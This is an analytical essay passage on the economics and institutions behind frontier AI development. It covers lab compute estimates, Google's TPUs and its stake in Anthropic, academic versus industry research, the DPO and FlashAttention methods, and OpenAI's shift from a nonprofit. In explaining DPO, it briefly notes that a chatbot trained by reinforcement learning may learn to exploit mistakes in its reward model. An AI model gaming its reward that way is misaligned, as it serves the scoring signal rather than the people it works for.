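The final run is only a small part of what a lab spends. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI divided its 2025 compute about equally between serving users and research and development. That puts the research half at more than $8 billion of the $17 billion total, so a run like Grok 4's would account for less than a tenth of it. Epoch also found that most of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to experiments rather than final training runs, and it sees the same pattern at other labs. Researchers try out designs on small models, compare mixtures of training data and abandon runs that go wrong. The Chinchilla team, for example, trained over 400 models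 to work out how to train the final one. The $5.6 million that the Chinese company DeepSeek quoted for a 2024 model covered only the final run, so it was a poor guide to the cost of becoming a frontier lab.

Someone who already knew exactly how to build a 2025 frontier model could copy it for well under a billion dollars. The research needed to work out how to build one costs several times as much, and whoever builds human-level AI first will have to pay for such research because there will be no earlier example to copy.

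### Who owns the chips, and who uses them

Chip designs differ between companies, so Epoch AI converts them all into H100-equivalents by comparing their top speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a fast, low-precision kind. Epoch AI's *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026) counts Google's seventh-generation TPU as about 2.3 H100s. This is a reasonable way to measure the size of a fleet, but it ignores differences in memory and in how quickly chips exchange data, which also affect training speed.

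The AI Index puts the world's total AI compute at 17.1 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, after growth of about 3.3 times a year since 2022. The total is probably too low, because the count for the last quarter looks incomplete. The index's chart, which draws on Epoch AI's data, shows a rise of 3.9 million in the third quarter of 2025 but only half a million in the fourth. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* put sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million. It estimated that 16 million of those were running, assuming chips take about three months to install.

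Google had about 5 million AI chips, a quarter of those sold, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). Epoch AI calculates that Google and four other American companies (Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) together held 71% at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. Companies in China together held just over 5%, not counting smuggled chips or computers they rented abroad.

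But owning chips and having them available for AI research are different things. OpenAI and Anthropic own very few and rent nearly everything they use, while Google rents a large part of its fleet to cloud customers and needs more for its other products. Epoch AI has estimated how much each of the biggest American labs actually had for research, training and serving users in December 2025, in H100-equivalents:

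| Lab | Central estimate | 90% range |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25 to 2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01 to 2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84 to 1.72 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61 to 1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55 to 0.70 million |

On these figures, Google DeepMind had about a third of its parent's chips. The range for DeepMind is especially wide because Google doesn't disclose how it divides its chips, and Epoch's guess in May had been slightly under half. OpenAI and DeepMind are too close to tell which had more computing power. Google has many more chips it could give DeepMind if it thought human-level AI was near, but it couldn't reassign them freely because it has promised much of the capacity to customers under long contracts.

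These estimates are a year old, and OpenAI now spends three times as much. Anthropic has since signed very large deals, and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, has started renting some of its data-centre capacity to other companies, including Anthropic and Google. Google is the world's largest owner of AI chips, so if it is renting from a competitor, it presumably doesn't have as many as it wants.

### What TPUs do for Google's costs

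TPUs provide about three quarters of Google's computing capacity, while the other big owners rely mainly on Nvidia, according to Epoch AI's *Who owns the world's compute?*. The simplest advantage of TPUs is price. Nvidia's gross margin has been around 75% in recent years, so a chip it sells for $30,000 costs roughly $7,500 to produce. Google designs TPUs with the chip company Broadcom and has them made by TSMC in Taiwan. It has to pay both companies and its own designers, but it avoids paying most of Nvidia's profit. The design work costs about the same whether Google makes ten thousand chips or several million, so the saving per chip grows with the size of the fleet, and a smaller company couldn't spread the cost as widely.

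Google can also design its chips around the arithmetic its models use most. ITPro's *Anthropic pens multi-gigawatt TPU deal with Google and Broadcom* reports Google's claim that TPUs do very well on computation per watt. Efficiency matters when electricity is scarce, but Google sells the chips, so its claim needs some caution.

The saving is smaller than it looks, because other companies will pay for TPUs. If Google could rent a chip to Anthropic for $2 an hour, giving it to DeepMind instead means forgoing that $2 an hour, however little the chip cost to make. But TPUs clearly make Google richer. Google Cloud's revenue rose 103% in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, which the company attributed partly to sales of TPU systems, according to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL Stock Slumps 11% After-Hours* (2026). TPUs also give Google some protection if Nvidia raises its prices or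 runs short, but not from problems at TSMC, which makes almost every leading AI chip, including Nvidia's.

Koray Kavukcuoglu, who took over Google DeepMind from Hassabis in August, told the Financial Times that computing infrastructure and custom chips are among Google's advantages, according to Mint (2026). He has an interest in saying so, but the figures mostly support him. They don't show that his lab has more computing power than OpenAI.

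### Alphabet's profits and its rivals' investors

Alphabet made an operating profit of $40.6 billion in the third quarter of 2026 on revenue of $127.6 billion, half of it from search, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026). Its net profit for the first nine months of the year was $200.9 billion, according to ABC Color's *Alphabet gana 200.855 millones de dólares en nueve meses* (2026). Operating profits of around $40 billion a quarter can't account for that much, so much of the rest must have come from increases in the value of Alphabet's investments. It can't spend those gains on chips unless it sells the investments. Some of them fell in value in the third quarter, and Alphabet recorded a loss of $8.7 billion on its shareholdings.

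Alphabet plans capital spending of $195 billion to $205 billion for 2026, and its finance chief expects a significant increase in 2027, according to TheWrap's *YouTube Ad Revenue Jumps 9% in Third Quarter* (2026). The money buys buildings, power equipment and chips that will last for years, and search, YouTube and cloud customers will use much of this capacity. For scale, $200 billion would pay for nearly 300 training runs the size of Grok 4's at $700 million each, though Alphabet isn't planning anything close to that many.

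Even Alphabet can no longer pay for all its capital spending out of its income. That spending came to $51.4 billion in the third quarter, more than its operating profit, and its free cash flow (cash from the business minus capital spending) was minus $9.1 billion. That was the second negative quarter in a row, Asianet Newsable reports, and analysts expect more well into 2027. Alphabet borrowed $28.7 billion and sold $12.4 billion of new shares during the quarter. In June, Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) reported that Google planned to raise $80 billion for its AI expansion. *Google ad clicks gain 8% in Q3* (Rijo, 2026) reports that Alphabet's latest filing lists $1.08 trillion of commitments, some running past 2031. Investors seem uneasy, and the shares fell by about a tenth in the hours after the results.

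OpenAI and Anthropic have much smaller businesses, but they have had little trouble raising money. OpenAI told investors in October that its annualised revenue was $50 billion and would reach $70 billion by the end of the year, according to a Reuters report cited in The Paypers' *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (2026). An Axios report in September had already put the figure near $70 billion, perhaps because its sources were giving the projection. OpenAI's compute bill for 2026, also about $50 billion, roughly equals a year's revenue at the October rate, before staff costs, and investors have to cover the shortfall. OpenAI changed its legal form in 2025 partly to make raising money easier, and is reportedly seeking more at a valuation of $1.25 trillion.

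Anthropic's revenue was $41 million in 2023, $386 million in 2024 and $4.6 billion in 2025, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic's IPO* (2026). Israel National News' *From record IPO to market surge* (2026) reports revenue of about $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. At that rate, a year's revenue would be $68 billion, more than OpenAI's October figure, but Anthropic counts the full price of sales made through cloud companies, including the share those companies keep. Anthropic lost $8.1 billion on its operations in 2025 and made its first operating profit, close to $1 billion, in the second quarter of 2026.

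In November 2026 Anthropic listed its shares on the Nasdaq exchange. The sale raised $81.3 billion, nearly all of it for the company itself, and Anthropic sold another $26 billion of shares privately to a group of technology companies. Together, the two sales equal about half of what Alphabet will spend on capital projects in 2026. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a review of the company's prospectus, that Anthropic had raised $141 billion before these sales and still had $131 billion of it. By the end of the year, a lack of cash was not limiting Anthropic.

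Anthropic has also promised to spend far more than it has. Its filing of 2 November lists $895.4 billion of purchase and lease commitments, although $213.8 billion of that is conditional or can be cancelled, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows Google's $10 Billion Option and TPU Use* (2026). Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, has said that the company could go bankrupt if he misjudged its growth by a year. He has to order capacity years before he knows how many customers will want it.

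Alphabet's wealth would matter most if investors lost interest in AI for a few years. Alphabet could cut its building programme and fund DeepMind from search profits, while its competitors would have to rely on their own revenue with hundreds of billions of dollars in bills still to come. While investors are keen, that wealth doesn't let Google spend vastly more on AI research than OpenAI or Anthropic, so it gives Google a better chance in a long race than in a short one. A severe fall in the market would hurt Google too, because some of these competitors are among its largest cloud customers.

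### Google's stake in Anthropic

Google has invested about $23 billion in Anthropic and has promised $20 billion more if the company meets performance targets, Hindustan Times reports. It also had an option to buy up to $10 billion of shares at the public offering price, and it bought shares in the November private sale. In return, Google gets a very big customer and, if Anthropic succeeds, a share of the profits.

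Anthropic agreed in October 2025 to use up to a million TPUs, which need over a gigawatt of power. In April 2026 it signed up for another 3.5 gigawatts, starting in 2027. For comparison, OpenAI's whole fleet used 1.9 gigawatts at the end of 2025. Anthropic has committed to pay Google at least $114.5 billion by 2033, whether or not it uses the capacity. It expects to spend another $125 billion to $150 billion on TPU capacity from Google and other providers for delivery between 2028 and 2031.

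Google takes on some of the risk as well. It has agreed to cover up to $44 billion in rent on data centres it doesn't own, up from $6.5 billion in September 2025, according to *Google now guarantees $44bn of other people's rent* (Dina, 2026). A young AI company may find it hard to persuade a landlord or a bank that it will still be paying in ten years. With Google's guarantee, the data centre gets built and Google sells the chips to fill it, but Google owes the rent if the tenant fails.

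Critics call arrangements like these circular, because Google invests cash in Anthropic and Anthropic pays it back to Google for computing. Such arrangements can make demand for AI look stronger than it is. The criticism is partly fair, but Anthropic has committed to pay Google much more than Google is investing, so it will have to get most of the money from customers and other investors.

I would normally take the builder of an AI to be the organisation that designs the training, owns the finished parameters and decides what to do with them. By that standard, if Anthropic trained the first human-level AI on Google's chips, Google would not have built it.

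 ​Otherwise Microsoft, whose data centres OpenAI has used for years, would have built ChatGPT.

Google also has little formal control over Anthropic. The New York Times reported in March 2025, citing court documents, that Google owned 14% of the company but had no voting rights or board seats. That percentage may have changed since. According to Daily Sabah, Anthropic's seven co-founders now jointly control a special share that carries 50.1% of the votes on major corporate matters.

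Google has some informal power over Anthropic. It resells Anthropic's Claude models to its cloud customers alongside its own competing Gemini models. Anthropic warns in its prospectus that the cloud companies can see its prices and could favour their own models. Google could also keep its newest chips for DeepMind once its existing contracts run out. Anthropic has protected itself by using chips from several suppliers, including Amazon, Nvidia and AMD. As of April 2026, Amazon was still its main training partner.

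A success for Anthropic would therefore count as a success for industry labs but not for Google DeepMind, even though Google would make a lot of money from it. The deals also suggest that Google's leaders aren't certain DeepMind will win. If they were, they would have less reason to sell a competitor so many of the chips DeepMind could use.

### Whether falling costs let others in

The cost of reaching any given level of ability falls quickly, which may open the field to smaller organisations. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates, from more than 200 language model results published between 2012 and 2023, that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of 5 to 14 months. At that rate, a result that costs $700 million today would cost about $11 million in four years, even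 if chips got no cheaper. The best chips also now do about ten times as much computation per watt as those of a decade ago.

The AI Index gives a recent example. OLMo 3.1 Think 32B, from the nonprofit Allen Institute for AI, has nearly 90 times fewer parameters than Grok 4, and the index credits careful selection of training data for its "comparable results" on several tests. That phrase overstates the results, at least in mathematics. On a 2025 competition exam, the index's chart gives OLMo 3 a score of 78.1%, which is strong for such a small model, but the leading commercial models shown all scored above 90%.

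Making cheaper copies of existing models doesn't help a lab much with being first, however, because the leading labs use the same improvements and keep spending more. Suppose one lab has a hundred times as much compute as another, and a new method makes training three times as efficient. If both labs use it, the first can still do a hundred times as much training as the second. *The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (Cottier et al., 2024) estimated that the cost of the most expensive training runs had grown about 2.4 times a year since 2016, and would pass $1 billion by 2027 if the trend continued.

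Larger labs may even gain more from better algorithms than smaller ones do. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach et al., 2025) tested many of the important improvements from 2012 to 2023 on small models and could explain only a small part of the estimated progress. Most of the gain came from methods that help more as compute increases, above all the switch from recurrent networks to the transformer. The paper concluded that algorithmic progress for small models had been much slower than people had thought. If so, the eight-month halving time fits the largest labs better than small groups.

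Small groups also need to learn about the improvements, because a method kept inside one company lowers costs only for that company. DeepMind published the Chinchilla result and Google published the transformer, but companies have since become more secretive. According to the AI Index, 80 of the 95 notable models of 2025 came out without their training code, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the size of their most expensive models or how much text they used.

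A small organisation's best chance would be a method that the large labs don't have and that works without enormous amounts of compute. The organisation would also have to use the method before anyone else learned of it. The transformer cost very little to train in 2017, but OpenAI, which was willing to pay for GPT-3, gained the most from it.

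## How universities compare with industry

Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 AI models that Epoch AI listed as notable in 2025, and universities working alone made one. Universities still write more of the most-cited AI papers than companies do, and they train most of the researchers companies hire. They also invent methods that the large labs adopt, sometimes within a year or two. But a typical academic group has only a handful of GPUs, and even the biggest public research computers are much smaller than the clusters used to train frontier models.

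### Counting notable models

Of the other seven notable models of 2025, five were collaborations between companies and universities and two came from other kinds of organisation, according to Stanford HAI's 2026 index. OpenAI made 19 models that year, Google 12 and Alibaba 11. Google has the largest total since 2014, with 191, followed by Meta with 86 and OpenAI with 59. The most productive universities, Stanford and Tsinghua, have 26 each. Google built most of its lead before 2025, though. About 6% of its models date from that year, compared with nearly a third of OpenAI's.

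Universities used to be ahead of industry. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton at the University of Toronto trained AlexNet, a network that recognises objects in photographs, on two gaming graphics cards in less than a week. It won that year's main image-recognition contest by a wide margin and persuaded many researchers to take neural networks seriously. Google bought the three men's start-up a few months later. According to Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025*, universities released more notable models than companies until 2014, and companies have led since.

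The size of the lead depends partly on what counts as notable. Our World in Data's *Affiliation of research teams building notable AI systems, by year of publication* lists Epoch AI's five criteria, and a model has to meet only one. It must have improved on the state of the art, attracted many citations, had over a million monthly users, been historically important, or cost more than $1 million to train. Very few university projects have a million users or a million dollars for a training run, so the user and cost criteria mostly add company models.

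Epoch AI also counts a model as joint only if industry and academia each supply at least 30% of its authors. A model built by nine company researchers and three academics counts as an industry model. This rule may hide some university work. Tsinghua helped build four of the 2025 models and the University of Illinois helped build three, but only six of the 95 count as academic or joint.

The counts also change as Epoch AI adds models to its database and reclassifies old ones. The 2025 edition of the index listed 61 notable models for 2024, and the 2026 edition lists 98 for the same year. Academic models may appear especially late, because a paper can take years to collect enough citations. The 2025 edition found no purely academic models for 2024 but cautioned against concluding that universities had produced nothing of note.

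The web version of Stanford HAI's *The 2026 AI Index Report* (2026) now credits the United States with 59 models for 2025 and China with 35, up from 50 and 30 in the printed chapter. Even if universities alone had produced all 14 extra models, companies would still have nearly six times as many as universities. Our World in Data's chart, which uses data from 26 November 2026, marks the 2026 count as incomplete, so 2025 is the latest full year.

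Industry still leads in large models when the data are selected without the tests of cost and users, which favour companies. *The Compute Divide in Machine Learning* (Besiroglu, Bergerson and colleagues, 2024) analysed 650 models from an older version of the data, which qualified through citations, historical importance or an advance on the state of the art. Among the quarter of models that used the most compute for their time, the share made by academic labs fell from about 65% in the early 2010s to about 10% in the early 2020s. Teams made up entirely of company researchers made about 81% of these large models in 2022.

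### Papers and secrecy

Companies do much worse in the index's list of the 100 most-cited AI papers of each year. Papers by company researchers alone fell from 19 in 2022 to seven in 2023 and six in 2024. Joint papers by companies and universities also fell, from 35 in 2022 to 25 in 2023. Purely academic papers rose from 27 to 42 between 2022 and 2023, and academia came first again in 2024. Google contributed to 20 of the top papers in 2022 but only seven in 2024, the same number as Stanford.

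Citations are only a rough guide to who is doing the important research. The most-cited papers of 2023 included OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and Meta's report on Llama 2, which other researchers cite largely because they use those models or compare their own with them. OpenAI's report was highly cited even though it didn't give the size of GPT-4. The rankings for recent years will also change as more citations come in.

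The fall could mean that companies are doing less basic research, or that they are keeping it secret. Basic research seemed to be thriving in companies in 2016, when the interview study *Corporate Disruption in the Science of Machine Learning* found that many researchers who had moved there from universities were still doing much the same kind of research. Those at start-ups, however, said their goals had become more practical.

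Google has since become more careful about what it publishes. In February 2023, less than three months after ChatGPT came out, Jeff Dean told Google's researchers that the company would share papers only after turning the work into products, according to the Washington Post. In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that Google DeepMind had made its internal reviews stricter and introduced a six-month embargo on "strategic" papers about generative AI. One researcher told the newspaper that he couldn't imagine the company publishing the transformer papers now. Google DeepMind replied that its teams would still be able to publish and contribute to the wider research community.

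The fall in top papers from companies is probably due more to secrecy than to a loss of interest in research. It came just after ChatGPT's release, when Google was tightening its publication rules and the labs' research budgets were growing quickly. Some of that money went into products, so basic research may have shrunk as a share of the work. Nobody outside the companies can count the papers they decided not to publish.

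Companies still publish AI research. They accounted for 7.1% of all AI papers in 2023, according to the 2025 index, and 11.5% in 2024, according to the 2026 index. This is weak evidence that their share grew, because the share of papers with no known country of origin nearly doubled at the same time, which suggests that the underlying records had changed.

Companies' secrecy gives them an advantage over universities. Google's researchers can read nearly everything that Stanford's researchers discover, while Stanford's must either wait for Google to publish or work out the results themselves. Researchers who change jobs take some of this knowledge with them, but they more often go to another company, which can pay them more and has the computers to use what they know.

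### How much computing academics have

Nur Ahmed, Muntasir Wahed and Neil Thompson reported in *Science* (2023) that industry's share of the biggest AI models rose from 11% in 2010 to 96% in 2021, when its models were on average 29 times larger than academic ones. The share of papers at leading conferences with at least one company author rose more slowly, from 22% in 2000 to 38% in 2020. In *The De-democratization of AI* (2020), Ahmed and Wahed found that companies' share of deep-learning papers grew faster after 2012, the year of AlexNet, and that the largest technology firms seemed to account for most of the growth.

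These studies are less independent than they look. Thompson also worked on *The Compute Divide*, and that paper's list of models comes from the same project that supplies the AI Index. But Besiroglu and colleagues collected separate evidence from 2,333 papers at the 2021 NeurIPS conference, one of the largest in machine learning. They calculated the top speed of the hardware each team reported using. Teams with company authors had hardware about five times as powerful as academic teams had on average, and around 30% of them had more computing power than the best-equipped academic team. Many other company teams had no more than academics did. The average is therefore a poor guide to who could build a frontier model, because only the best-equipped teams could do so.

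The gap was much wider for large language models and similar systems. Of the 23 models with over a billion parameters released in 2022, companies working alone released 16 and universities working alone released one. The largest model of this kind from an academic-led team was ProtT5-XXL, which was trained on protein sequences instead of ordinary text. The team used supercomputers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, but training took less than 1% of the compute used for the largest company model.

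Besiroglu and colleagues give several reasons for the gap besides money. A large training run needs engineers who can split one network across thousands of chips and deal with the ones that fail, while PhD students usually work alone or in small teams. Many company labs can also use an affiliated cloud business's data centres for free or at a discount. Some academics have other interests, since a small improvement on a well-studied problem may be valuable to a company even if scientists learn very little from it.

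Academics seem to leave a topic as it gets more expensive. A study of about 1.2 million papers used terms such as "GPU" and "large-scale" in the abstracts as a sign of cost. A 10% rise in these terms went with a 1.73% fall in the share of papers by purely academic teams, and a 2.76% fall in language modelling. This is only a correlation. High costs may have driven academics out, but companies may also have flooded into the same topics because they expected to make money.

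In 2024, Apoorv Khandelwal and colleagues at Brown University asked 50 researchers at 35 institutions what computing they could use. Most had between one and eight GPUs at a time, and few had any money to rent more. The team then found that four GPUs, with better settings, could train Pythia-1B, a language model with a billion parameters, in 18 days. EleutherAI had originally trained it in three days on 64 GPUs. The result is encouraging for anyone who wants to study how language models learn, but training Grok 4 took nearly 300,000 times as much compute as training Pythia-1B, by the rule of six operations per parameter per token.

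Many academics therefore work on models that companies have released. By 2021 about 3% of the papers at NeurIPS, 65 in all, studied or experimented with Google's BERT and its relatives. In early 2025 a team led by Stanford researchers made a strong reasoning model called s1 with 26 minutes of training on 16 H100s. They could do this so cheaply because they started from a 32-billion-parameter model that Alibaba had already trained, and used 1,000 worked solutions written by one of Google's models.

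Universities can do much more with a national supercomputer. Swiss researchers used one to train the larger version of Apertus, which has 70 billion parameters, on 15 trillion tokens. By the same rule, this took about 6 × 10²⁴ operations, over 3,000 times as many as Pythia-1B and about an eightieth of Grok 4's total. Apertus came out two months after Grok 4, so an unusually well-equipped academic project was still far behind the leading companies in compute.

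### Where new PhDs go

In 2010 companies in the United States and Canada hired 76 new AI PhDs and universities hired 72. In 2022 companies hired 280 and universities 79. In 2024 universities hired 145, while companies hired 288, barely more than in 2022. Among graduates who went into industry, academia or government, the share choosing industry fell from 77% to 65%. Stanford HAI takes this as evidence against the popular idea of a "brain drain".

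The figures suggest that universities can still attract young researchers, but they don't show who is getting the best ones. A survey of first jobs also misses anyone who moves to a company a few years later. Experienced academics matter a great deal because one professor may lead a group of twenty. In 2016, *The Future of Computing Research* already described companies hiring faculty members, and sometimes entire research groups, once a subject such as speech recognition or computer vision became useful to them.

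Universities also appear to have jobs to offer. American and Canadian computing departments had 6,683 faculty members and postdoctoral researchers in 2024–25 and expected to have about 7,500 two years later. Universities are probably shorter of the chips and engineers needed to build frontier models than of people with doctorates.

### University methods that the large labs adopted

A small group can still produce a good method. *Industry and Academic Research in Computer Vision* (2021) notes that some industry leaders expect the next great idea to come from a university. Two recent methods from Stanford show that improving the way companies train their models can take very little computing.

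One concerns how to make a chatbot give answers that people like. In the method that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, people compare pairs of answers, and engineers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people will prefer. The chatbot then learns by reinforcement learning to write answers that the reward model scores highly. This takes a lot of computation because the chatbot has to keep writing new answers during training, and it is often unstable because the chatbot may learn to exploit mistakes in the reward model.

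In 2023 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues at Stanford found a way to do without both the reward model and the reinforcement learning. They started from the goal of the usual method, which is to earn a high reward without moving too far from the original chatbot. A number β sets how strongly training discourages such movement. The team used a known result about the best possible chatbot for this goal:

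r(x, y) = β log [π(y|x) / π₀(y|x)] + c(x)

Here r is the reward for giving answer y to question x. π(y|x) is the probability that the new chatbot gives that answer, and π₀(y|x) is the probability that the original did. The last term, c(x), is hard to calculate, but it depends only on the question. When people compare two answers to the same question, c(x) is the same for both and cancels out. The team could therefore train the chatbot on people's choices directly, by making this loss as small as possible:

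loss = −log σ(β log [π(w|x) / π₀(w|x)] − β log [π(l|x) / π₀(l|x)])

In this formula, w is the answer people preferred, l is the one they rejected, and σ turns any number into a probability. At the start, the new chatbot is identical to the original, so both logarithms are zero and the loss is 0.69. If β is 0.1 and training doubles the probability of the preferred answer and halves that of the rejected one, the number inside σ becomes about 0.14 and the loss falls to 0.63.

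The Stanford team tested this method, direct preference optimisation (DPO), on models with up to about six billion parameters. Meta used it the following year to train Llama 3, and OpenAI later offered it to customers for adapting its models. But the large labs still rely on reinforcement learning for mathematics and programming.

The other method, FlashAttention, makes transformers run faster without changing their results. For a text of 8,000 tokens, each attention operation produces a table of 64 million scores. A GPU has a large main memory and a much smaller, faster one next to its processors. Standard programs wrote the whole table to the main memory, read it back to apply the softmax function, and then wrote and read it again, which left the processors idle much of the time.

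Tri Dao and colleagues at Stanford and the University at Buffalo avoided this in 2022 by processing the table in small blocks that fit in the fast memory. Softmax divides each weight by a total over the whole row, which isn't available until every block has been processed. Their method, FlashAttention, therefore keeps a running total and a running weighted sum of the values. It also tracks the largest score so far and subtracts it from the others to keep the numbers from getting too big. If a new block contains a larger score, the program multiplies its earlier totals by a correction factor. After the last block, dividing the weighted sum by the total gives the same answer as the standard method, apart from tiny rounding differences.

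FlashAttention does slightly more arithmetic than earlier methods but moves far less data. It trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, up to three times as fast as a widely used version of the code. Meta used part of the method in its first Llama model in early 2023, and FlashAttention soon became standard in software for training language models.

Universities have contributed larger ideas as well. Many image generators rely on diffusion, which trains a network to remove random noise from pictures so that it can gradually turn pure noise into a new image. Jascha Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Stanford and Berkeley proposed this in 2015. In 2020 a Berkeley team made it work well, training one of its models in under 11 hours on TPUs that Google provided. By 2022 OpenAI and Google had both built image generators on the method, and Jonathan Ho, who led the Berkeley work, had moved to Google.

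These examples suggest that a university could well supply an idea that human-level AI needs, but is unlikely to build the system itself. The large labs could soon use any published idea with far more compute. Researchers who kept the idea secret and raised money to develop it would probably have to start a company, as the AlexNet team did.

### Public research computers

Governments have tried to narrow the gap by giving academics access to shared computers. In January 2023, a US government task force proposed spending $2.6 billion over six years on a National AI Research Resource (NAIRR). At its budgeted rate for 2026, OpenAI would spend that much on compute in about 19 days. The National Science Foundation started a smaller pilot in 2024, using computers and cloud credits from government agencies and companies. By one estimate, the pilot began with the equivalent of about 5,000 H100s.

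The table shows how long the NAIRR pilot and three European research computers would take to repeat Grok 4's training run of about 350 million chip-hours, if each chip were equivalent to one H100 and nobody else used the machine.

| Computer | AI chips | Time to repeat Grok 4's run |
|---|---|---|
| NAIRR pilot at its launch | About 5,000 | 8 years |
| Isambard-AI, Britain | 5,448 | 7 years |
| Alps, Switzerland | 10,752 | 3 years and 9 months |
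| JUPITER, Germany | About 24,000 | 1 year and 8 months |
| A company cluster | 100,000 | 5 months |

JUPITER could therefore train such a model in principle, but the result would match one that a company released in 2025, and companies are adding chips much faster than governments are. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* estimates that Broadcom shipped TPUs equal to 2 million H100s in the third quarter of 2026. At that rate, Broadcom ships the equivalent of JUPITER in a little over a day and of Isambard-AI in about six hours.

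How these programmes share out their computers is an even bigger obstacle. The NAIRR pilot has divided its resources among hundreds of projects, which makes sense if the aim is to support as much good research as possible. But a frontier run needs one team to have nearly the whole machine for months, after many smaller preparatory experiments. Besiroglu and colleagues would rather see public computing go to research that companies neglect, such as making large models safer and easier to understand, or building models for rare languages and tropical diseases. They also favour risky research into new approaches, which is probably the most likely way for a public computer to affect who builds human-level AI.

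## Nonprofits and governments as possible builders

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that hoped to build human-level AI before Google did. Within two years its founders decided that donations would never pay for enough computers, and in 2019 they set up a company that could take investment. Nonprofits that still rely on grants and donations make much smaller models. Governments could afford to compete, and by one rough count the US government has controlled more than a quarter of major inventions. But the big AI programmes that the United States, China and the European Union launched in 2025 mostly supply money and chips to scientists and companies.

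### OpenAI's answer to Google

In May 2015 Sam Altman, who then ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, emailed Elon Musk that he thought it was almost certainly impossible to stop humanity from developing AI, so "it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first". He suggested a "Manhattan Project for AI". Some kind of nonprofit would hold the technology for the world, and the researchers would earn what they might at a successful start-up. The email came out in Musk's later lawsuit against OpenAI, and *OpenAI Email Archives (from Musk v. Altman and OpenAI blog)* reprints it. Google had bought DeepMind in 2014, and in 2016 Musk wrote that DeepMind was causing him "extreme mental stress".

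In its public announcement in December 2015, OpenAI said that when human-level AI came within reach, the world would need a leading research institution that could put a good outcome for everyone ahead of its own interests (OpenAI, 2015). OpenAI would encourage its researchers to publish their work and would share any patents. The announcement didn't mention Google. Musk already had doubts about the legal form and had suggested an ordinary company with a nonprofit beside it.

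Altman and Greg Brockman had planned to raise $100 million for OpenAI. Musk told them this would sound hopeless next to what Google and Facebook were spending, and that they should announce $1 billion, with him covering whatever nobody else gave. They announced $1 billion, but OpenAI (2024) says the nonprofit received less than $45 million from Musk and more than $90 million from other donors. The total, roughly $135 million, was less than a quarter of what DeepMind lost in 2019 alone.

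Being a nonprofit helped OpenAI recruit people who cared about its mission, but OpenAI couldn't match its rivals' pay. On the day of the launch, Altman heard that DeepMind was about to make large counteroffers to the whole team, and OpenAI raised each founding staff member's salary by $100,000. A few months later, Brockman was offering new researchers $175,000 a year plus a bonus of about $125,000, while Google was paying one of the people he wanted $165,000 in cash and $600,000 in shares.

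### Why donations were not enough

In February 2016 Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told Musk that good ideas mattered more than big computers. But by June 2017 he thought that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly, according to emails that OpenAI (2024) published during Musk's lawsuit. He explained that a large cluster had once let a lab run more experiments but not bigger ones, so a university could still compete with Google. Then engineers learned to spread a single experiment across hundreds of GPUs, and the smallest cluster that could compete became 10 to 100 times larger.

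OpenAI had 600 GPUs at the time, and Sutskever guessed that Google Brain had about 100,000. He wanted 5,000 as soon as possible, which would cost up to $12 million to buy and another $5 million to $6 million to run for a year. After that, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially, though he believed OpenAI could build AGI with "less than $10B in hardware". That estimate now looks much too low, since OpenAI has committed about five times as much to compute for 2026 alone.

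The founders agreed that they needed a for-profit company but disagreed about who should run it. Musk wanted to be chief executive and own a majority of the shares. Sutskever and Brockman objected that this could give him absolute control over AGI, and that they had started OpenAI partly out of fear that Demis Hassabis might gain such control. Musk stopped funding the nonprofit and left its board in February 2018.

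In January 2018 Brockman wrote that OpenAI should still "try our best to remain a non-profit", because the moral high ground was its biggest asset. But after talking to possible backers, he also reported some appetite for donations and a "very large appetite for investments". Wealthy people who believed in AGI were apparently willing to put in far more if they might make a profit.

In December 2018, Musk estimated that OpenAI had zero chance of staying relevant without a dramatic change in its execution and resources. "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it," he wrote.

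Three months later, OpenAI (2019) announced a "capped-profit" company, OpenAI LP, controlled by the nonprofit's board, and said it would have to invest billions of dollars in computing and staff. The first investors could receive at most 100 times what they put in, and anything above that would go to the nonprofit. Only a minority of the board could own a stake in the company, and those members couldn't vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission.

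In July 2019 Microsoft agreed to invest $1 billion in OpenAI (Bass, *Microsoft Invests $1 Billion in Partnership With Elon Musk's OpenAI*, 2019). That was more than seven times what the nonprofit had ever raised in donations. A few months later Altman said that OpenAI would "need more capital than any non-profit has ever raised, probably" (Fortune, 2019). United Way, a very large charity, says it raises $4.6 billion every year, according to the same article. So it is possible for a charity to raise billions a year, but OpenAI would have had to do it for a risky research project with about a hundred staff.

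OpenAI selected which emails to publish in order to defend itself in court. They are still fairly good evidence about cost, because Musk, its opponent in the case, made the same argument in his own emails.

### What the nonprofit still controls

OpenAI changed its legal form again in October 2025. The nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the business became OpenAI Group, a public benefit corporation, meaning a company that has to pursue a stated mission as well as profit. OpenAI had first proposed to end the nonprofit's oversight of the business, but it dropped this plan after pressure from the attorneys general of Delaware, where it is incorporated, and California, where it is based.

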